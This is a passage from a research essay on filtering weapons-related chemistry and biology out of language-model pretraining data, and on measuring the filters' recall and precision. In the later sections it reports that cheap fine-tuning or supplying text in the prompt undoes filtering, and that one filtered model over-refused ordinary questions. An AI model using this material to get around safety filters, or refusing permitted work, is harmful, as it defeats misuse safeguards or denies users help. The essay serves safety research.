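The web pages added in the second row don't answer this objection, even though recall stayed at 98%. The researchers took these pages from ones the blocklist had already flagged, so none of them could count as a miss. The blocklist missed 194 documents in both rows (1.98% of 9,782 in the first and 1.79% of 10,809 in the second), and recall rose slightly only because the total grew.

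The false alarms fit the same explanation. The first row's precision of 58.3% implies about 6,860 false alarms, and the second row's 44.0% implies about 13,500. The increase is almost exactly the number of harmless web pages the researchers added. The first row is still informative about precision. The blocklist flagged more than half of the 12,884 off-target documents, most of them about general biology.

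### How the list did on web pages

The labels for those web pages give a better idea of precision in practice. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 flagged pages, and it judged that 8,538 of them, or 11.4%, contained the target knowledge. An expert might have accepted fewer, because the prompt told the model to lean towards including borderline text. If the sample is representative, about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million flagged documents contained the target knowledge.

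The researchers read a few removed documents and concluded that their false-positive rate was probably high. Common false positives included non-technical writing about the COVID-19 pandemic, and one removed page was a news story about oil prices. The researchers had chosen to over-filter, so they set the classifier's threshold at only 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Recall on the web depends on the 375 million documents that the blocklist did not flag, and nobody has labelled a sample of those. The possible answers vary widely:

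| Unflagged documents on target | Number missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37,500 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |

The researchers say they did not measure their filters on the real training data because labelling large amounts of it is hard. They argue instead that recall must have been high enough because the filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subjects. If someone read 3,000 random unflagged documents and found none on target, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged documents were on target. Llama had already labelled 25 times that many flagged pages, so it could have made a first pass over a few thousand unflagged ones, and a person could have checked those it marked.

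The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* has a similar weakness. Its developers designed the list to catch all 230 unwanted documents in their labelled set, so its recall on those documents doesn't predict its recall on others. They also found many of the documents by searching a web collection for science-fiction terms, so documents about hostile AI that used none of those terms were unlikely to be included.

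A blocklist is also harder to adjust than a classifier. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* shows that a developer can make up for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold, which trades precision for recall. The nearest equivalent for a blocklist is to require one matching term instead of two, which would flag far more harmless text when the terms are as general as "memory B cells".

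### Anthropic's list of harmful names

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of scoring a document for CBRN content:

| Method | How it scores a document | Model it uses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | A language model checks the document against written rules on harmful content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A language model that has trained on labelled examples gives a score | One much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.94 |
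| Holdout loss | Two models predict the text; a high score means that the one specialised in harmful CBRN material does much better | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lower |
| FastText | A simple program weighs the words and word pairs | Far cheaper than the small model | Lower |
| Named-entity match | A program measures the density of listed names | None | Not scored |

The researchers had no labelled documents to test on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless examples by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Telling these answers apart is probably much easier than sorting web pages.

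The researchers left the list of names out of this comparison because they had designed it to capture only some kinds of harm. The list therefore has no published recall, precision or F1. The researchers also did not publish the names, so outsiders can't tell how many chemicals are on the list or in what forms they appear.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and tested both on four-choice WMDP questions. The fine-tuned classifier, which took less compute, scored the whole collection. At the chosen threshold, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering reduced the margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, a relative reduction of 33% but an absolute one of only 2.9 points. Each accuracy figure has a margin of ±0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the relative reduction is 33% plus or minus about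 six points. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop.

This result comes from the fine-tuned classifier alone. When the researchers also used the list of names to flag documents, the trade-off between removing harmful knowledge and keeping useful knowledge did not consistently improve. They suggest that the classifier was already catching much of the text that contained the listed names.

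This result is evidence against adding a name list to a good classifier that scores every document. It is less informative about a cascade, whose performance depends on how many harmful documents contain a listed name. The researchers probably had the data to estimate this, because the classifier had scored every document in the collection and matching the list against the same documents would have taken very little compute. If the classifier flagged 1,000 documents and 700 of those contained a listed name, the list's recall relative to the classifier would be 70%. They did not report this figure, which would probably overestimate the list's true recall because both methods find the most obvious documents.

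The best-scoring classifier, which had an F1 of 0.96 on synthetic text, failed on real data. The researchers combined it with the fine-tuned classifier in a two-step filter, and models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that written rules may not capture a nuanced definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. The biology blocklist's 98% recall may also be a poor guide to how well it would filter pretraining data, although that test used real papers.

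Chen and colleagues also read samples of the documents their filter had flagged and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove. This supports the filter's precision, but reading flagged documents can't reveal what the filter missed.

### What developers disclose about chemistry

Other large developers describe their filters much more briefly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists CBRN among the content that the company's moderation tool and safety classifiers filter out of the training data. OpenAI adds that filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context, so most of its effective safety work happens after pretraining.

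OpenAI reused these filters for gpt-oss, two open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the filters removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The card's passage on filtering mentions chemistry only in the name of the filters, and it doesn't describe the method, the amount of text removed or the recall.

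*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on how attackers might misuse gpt-oss, reports that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. This is very different from filtering, because halving a dataset mainly makes a fact appear less often in training. If a fact appears in ten documents and each independently has an even chance of staying, the chance that all ten are removed is about one in a thousand.

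OpenAI also trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on harmful material, as an attacker might, and its safety advisers concluded that this model was still below the company's "High" level for biological and chemical capability. This is weak evidence about the filter, because only a comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model could show how much the filter contributed.

In the data section of its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI mentions classifiers that help keep out "harmful or sensitive content". The paragraph gives sexual material involving minors as its example and doesn't mention chemical weapons.

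In an April 2026 post about its Muse Spark model, Meta listed "filtering the data the model learns from" as the first stage of its protections. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model's chemical and biological capabilities as likely "high risk" before safeguards such as refusals and monitoring. Muse Spark answered 85.6% of WMDP's chemistry questions correctly, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than GPT-5.4, which scored 81.0%. If Meta's filter covered chemistry, the model still did about as well on this test as its competitors. However, WMDP questions avoid the most dangerous details, so a narrow filter would leave most of the material they cover in the training data.

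A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) thinks that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reveal little about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. Anthropic published its filtering study five days after that article. Secrecy also has a safety benefit, because a published blocklist would show people which names it lacks. But a recall figure reveals much less than the list, and a developer could publish one with a description of the test.

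### From biology to chemistry

O'Brien and colleagues say their method can apply to other subjects, and the procedure itself should work for chemistry. A developer would need labelled papers on weapons-relevant chemistry and a comparison set of ordinary chemistry. These may be expensive. The researchers note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The developer would also have to keep the dangerous papers secure.

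A list copied from the treaty would not achieve the same 98% recall. The biology blocklist contains a field's vocabulary, such as techniques, reagents and cell types, whereas the CWC's annex lists only the names and numbers of chemicals. A list of caffeine's names can't find a document that describes decaffeination without naming caffeine, but a list that included "green beans" might. Documents are also less likely to reach two hits with a treaty list.

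Pruning terms as O'Brien and colleagues did could also remove the names of chemicals that the treaty lists. Suppose a Schedule 3 chemical appears in 50 papers about weapons and 450 about manufacturing. It would score 10%, far below the 40% cutoff, so the developer would remove it from the filter's list. The developer could instead exempt treaty names from the test and accept the false alarms, or drop the name and rely on other terms to find relevant documents.

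Chemical names also vary more than most biological ones. A bacterium usually has one Latin name, which papers in any language use, while ethanolamine has at least 93 names in patents. A list that a language model extracts from English papers will contain only the forms used in them. The biology test would not have revealed this problem, or the loss from bad scans, because its papers and web pages were in English and most of its target documents were rewrites. A language model would probably correct misspelled names when rewriting a paper.

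The biology filter's false alarms included news about the pandemic, while a chemical filter would probably remove news and history about wars and attacks, along with safety and trade documents for industrial chemicals. A list limited to the full names of Schedule 1 agents would probably flag far less than 8% of a web collection, but adding Schedule 3 chemicals or military codes could greatly raise that share.

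We found no recall figure published by developers or academic researchers for a list of scheduled chemicals. A developer could estimate one by running a small classifier over a random sample of documents, including ones the list didn't flag, and having a chemist check the documents the classifier picks out. The list's recall is the share of confirmed documents that it also flagged. The sample would have to be large because relevant documents are rare. To measure a recall of about 90% to within five points, the developer would need about 140 confirmed documents. If one document in 100,000 is about chemical weapons, finding that many would mean scanning about 14 million.

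The computation is affordable. By the researchers' count, classifying the 34.5 million flagged documents in the biology study would take about 0.2% of the computation used for training, so classifying 14 million documents of similar length would take less than 0.1%. The chemist's time would probably cost more. If one in ten of the documents the classifier picked out were on target, someone would have to read 1,400 of them. The estimate would still leave out any document that the classifier also missed.

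## Does the text a filter misses change what the model knows?

A document that a filter misses does harm only if the model learns something from it. A filter may make a fact rarer without removing it, as OpenAI's halving of its biology datasets did. If a filter has 98% recall and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten documents containing a fact reaches the model is 18%, and for a hundred documents it is 87%. With 80% recall, the chance is 89% for ten documents.

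To find out whether a few exposures are enough for learning, researchers have trained models on filtered data and tested them. Chen and colleagues' test combined chemistry with three other subjects. The more detailed experiments removed data on biology, medicine or viral proteins, so they are only a rough guide to chemistry.

### What the filtered biology models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with four filtered ones. In each of the two training phases, the filter was either the biology blocklist alone or the blocklist followed by the classifier.

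The team tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, which never shows the model the options together and takes the one it rates most probable as its answer. Guessing scores 25% on that version too.

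| Main phase | Second phase | Multiple choice | Harder version | Average | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 56.2% |

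Filtering removed 59–67% of the unfiltered model's average margin above chance, while general-knowledge scores stayed within two points of the unfiltered model's. The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder version but 9 to 12 points above it on multiple choice.

Missed documents may explain some of that remainder, but probably not all of it. In a separate experiment, the team trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts and expected the models' scores to fall, but they often rose. The researchers suspect that these texts made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. A score above chance is therefore weak evidence that dangerous text got through.

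The four filtered models differ by about a point on average. With 868 multiple-choice questions, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points, so the table doesn't show which filter is best. In the second phase, the classifier put back nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged, with little effect on the scores, so those documents probably contained little of the tested knowledge. The comparison can't show what the model learned from documents the blocklist never flagged, because all four filters kept them.

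O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much looser filter, raising the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5. This filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million, which is close to the number of on-target documents implied by Llama's labels. Their table of filter combinations doesn't include this model, but they have released it, so anyone could test it on the same questions. A score near 30% would suggest that removing a small, well-chosen set of documents is enough. A score near 40% would suggest that the stricter filters worked because they also removed a lot of ordinary biology.

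### What leaks and labelling errors cost

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford ran the closest available test of imperfect recall. They could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine instead while trying to preserve biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For some, a classifier removed whole medical documents. For others, it judged each token, and the researchers either replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder or left them visible but didn't train the model to predict them.

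The study measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. When medical tokens were replaced, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

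Much of the difference probably comes from medical passages in documents that the filter kept. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but in 37% of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical, so at least 19% of all documents were above that level and stayed in the training data. When Rathi and Radford asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained on document-filtered data wrote that a cold occurs "when the temperature is below 40°F", then correctly listed coughing, sneezing and congestion as symptoms. A filter that acts only when a document contains two listed chemical names would leave similar passages in the training data.

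They then added errors on purpose. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. They flipped its decisions at random, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some ordinary ones came out, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each error rate. If the chance of a flip is r, the new error rate is

1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

Flipping one in twenty of a filter's decisions raises its error rate from 11% to 14.9%. Even a small increase made filtering significantly less effective when the error rate was low, but further errors made little difference once it was high. If the same holds for chemistry, the first few percent of missed text reduces the filter's effectiveness the most, and slightly improving a poor filter may achieve very little.

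Random flips are an imperfect model of a blocklist's mistakes. They scatter errors across the whole collection, so a few words of every medical passage get through. A blocklist misses whole documents, often of one kind, such as forum posts or badly scanned manuals. At a 5% miss rate, both could leave the same amount of text, but the blocklist would leave complete explanations, which might teach a model more than scattered words do. Random flips also delete ordinary text, which a blocklist's misses don't.

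In another experiment, they trained models on unfiltered data for the first 40% of training and filtered only after that, which made filtering about ten times less effective. This is relevant to recall because a model trained this way learns from roughly 40% of the medical text, as it would with a filter that had 60% recall throughout. The comparison is loose, because a model may forget some of what it learns early on.

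A developer with an inaccurate classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. Stricter filters suppressed knowledge of medicine more, but they also worsened performance on other subjects at any given model size. Larger models could still learn those other subjects from the remaining text.

They also tested whether a strong classifier could learn from a weak one's labels. Token classifiers did better than the weak classifier that had labelled their training data, but document classifiers did worse than the one that had labelled theirs. If a developer uses a list of chemical names to label documents and then trains a document classifier on those labels, the classifier might also fail to recognise the documents that the list missed. Adding it to the pipeline would then improve recall only slightly.

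### What a model can infer from related material

A model could still work out some of what a filter with perfect recall removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, and had them predict how mutations affect a protein.

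The researchers scored these predictions by how well their ranking agreed with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version and 0.071 for the filtered version. The filtered version thus improved about 36% as much, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 13–60%, although its training data contained no proteins labelled as viral. On non-viral proteins, it improved 99% as much as the unfiltered version.

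Close relatives of viral proteins remained in that model's training data and may explain some of the improvement. In chemistry, text about pesticides and flame retardants could have the same effect. When Maiwald and colleagues removed the viral proteins' close relatives from the training data, performance on non-viral proteins held up, but removing related text may do more harm in a subject as interconnected as chemistry.

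The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Filtering lowered the score on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. Because an average score can hide subjects on which the filter had little effect, a developer filtering for chemical weapons would need to test each class of agent separately.

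### Learning the removed material later

O'Brien and colleagues tested 10,000 steps of further training, or fine-tuning, on the collection of papers that had supplied their blocklist. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when models were fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores did not change in that test, which suggests that they lacked the knowledge and were not just suppressing it.

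Later studies make this resistance look less impressive. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing time, and conclude that the filter's effect could be reversed for less than $100. Full recovery may cost more, because the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting it to be the main obstacle. Text on real weapons would probably be harder to collect than the biology papers they used.

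Glarou and Jaggi used the same medical test as Rathi and Radford, with models of up to a billion parameters. They also tried adding a second safeguard during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to bring each study's largest models back to the unfiltered model's level:

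| What the developer did | Largest model | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed biology documents | 6.9 billion | Answering questions | More than 305 million tokens |
| Removed viral proteins | 3 billion | Predicting sequences | $47–79 of computing |
| Removed medical documents | 1 billion | Predicting medical text | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removed medical tokens | 1 billion | Predicting medical text | 0.23 million tokens |
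| Removed medical documents and added the second safeguard | 1 billion | Predicting medical text | 2.09 million tokens |

The biology and medical figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, largely because the studies measured different things. A hundred thousand tokens is about one book, which can't contain all the medical knowledge that a filter removed from billions of tokens. Much of the quick recovery must come from learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, or from drawing on related knowledge the model already had. Answering specific questions is a stricter test of knowledge. Neither measure shows whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

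Glarou and Jaggi's second safeguard could partly make up for a filter's poor recall. They applied it to only some of the removed documents, yet the models also became worse at predicting medical text from other sources. A filter that found only the most obvious documents about chemical weapons might therefore still supply enough examples to suppress the model's wider knowledge of the subject. The method also did some damage to the models' knowledge of biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, so a developer would have to check for similar damage to ordinary chemistry.

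Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but more in Maiwald and colleagues'. Neither study tested models above 3 billion parameters, so the trend is uncertain for the much larger models that developers now release. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that slip through a filter, in which case the benefit of filtering would eventually shrink with scale.

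### Knowledge in the prompt

An attacker can skip fine-tuning by putting the missing text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

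O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that finds such text by searching the web may offer little extra help, because the user could run the same search. That argument is weaker for a model that can combine many sources, correct their mistakes and explain the result to a beginner. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to test this.

A developer would still want a filtered model to refuse dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford tested refusals by training models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained on data with medical tokens replaced declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Removing whole documents that contain listed names could likewise lead a model to refuse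 ordinary chemistry questions.

### Is filtering worth doing for chemical weapons?

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, has argued on X that filtering is a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons, though he acknowledged the appeal of a model that has nothing dangerous to reveal. He said that removing only text directly related to these weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and he expected that making it work would mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check conversations, because it can update them when people find new ways around them.

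One of the researchers behind the biology study, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that the community needed more evidence before turning against filtering. The researcher asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a multi-stage pipeline, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. Such replacements had prevented most of the damage to ordinary knowledge in the biology study. The researcher also asked how Anthropic had measured dangerous capabilities, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Wei's post gave no figures, so outsiders can't answer these questions.

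The published experiments support parts of both positions. Chen and colleagues' filter removed only a third of their model's margin above chance on WMDP questions, which fits Wei's account. O'Brien and colleagues removed about two-thirds, but they deleted or checked more than 8% of all documents, many of them ordinary biology. The reply described the filtered models as close to random on WMDP, which is accurate for the harder version of the test but not for multiple choice.

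WMDP avoids the most dangerous details, so it may understate what a narrow filter achieves. If Anthropic relied on similar questions, a small effect would be weak evidence against narrow filtering. A test closer to real weapons work would be more informative, but publishing its questions would be risky.

Wei's point about tools has the strongest experimental support, because O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models made good use of text in the prompt. His preferred alternative, checking conversations, works only for models that a company runs on its own servers. Users of an open-weight model can remove such checks, so filtering is more useful for those models, even if someone with the right data can undo it with little effort.

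The reply also suggested a way to spare scientists the effects of filtering. A developer could train one filtered base model, release it to the public, and give registered researchers a copy trained further on the removed material. The fine-tuning results suggest that this further training would be inexpensive, because models relearn filtered material easily. That ease of relearning also makes filtering weak against a well-supplied attacker.

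For a list of agent names, the disagreement affects how much extra recall matters. If Wei is right, most of the useful knowledge is in ordinary chemistry text that names no agent, and raising the list's recall from 80% to 95% would change little about what the model knows. If a narrow filter can work, Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the last few points of recall matter most. A developer could test this by training small models on data with 0%, 5% and 20% of the known weapons documents left in, chosen first at random and then in clusters such as a single language. One full run of O'Brien and colleagues' model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or roughly $62,000 at an assumed $4 an hour. Rathi and Radford's label-noise experiments needed models less than a tenth the size of that one, so a first version of the test would cost far less.
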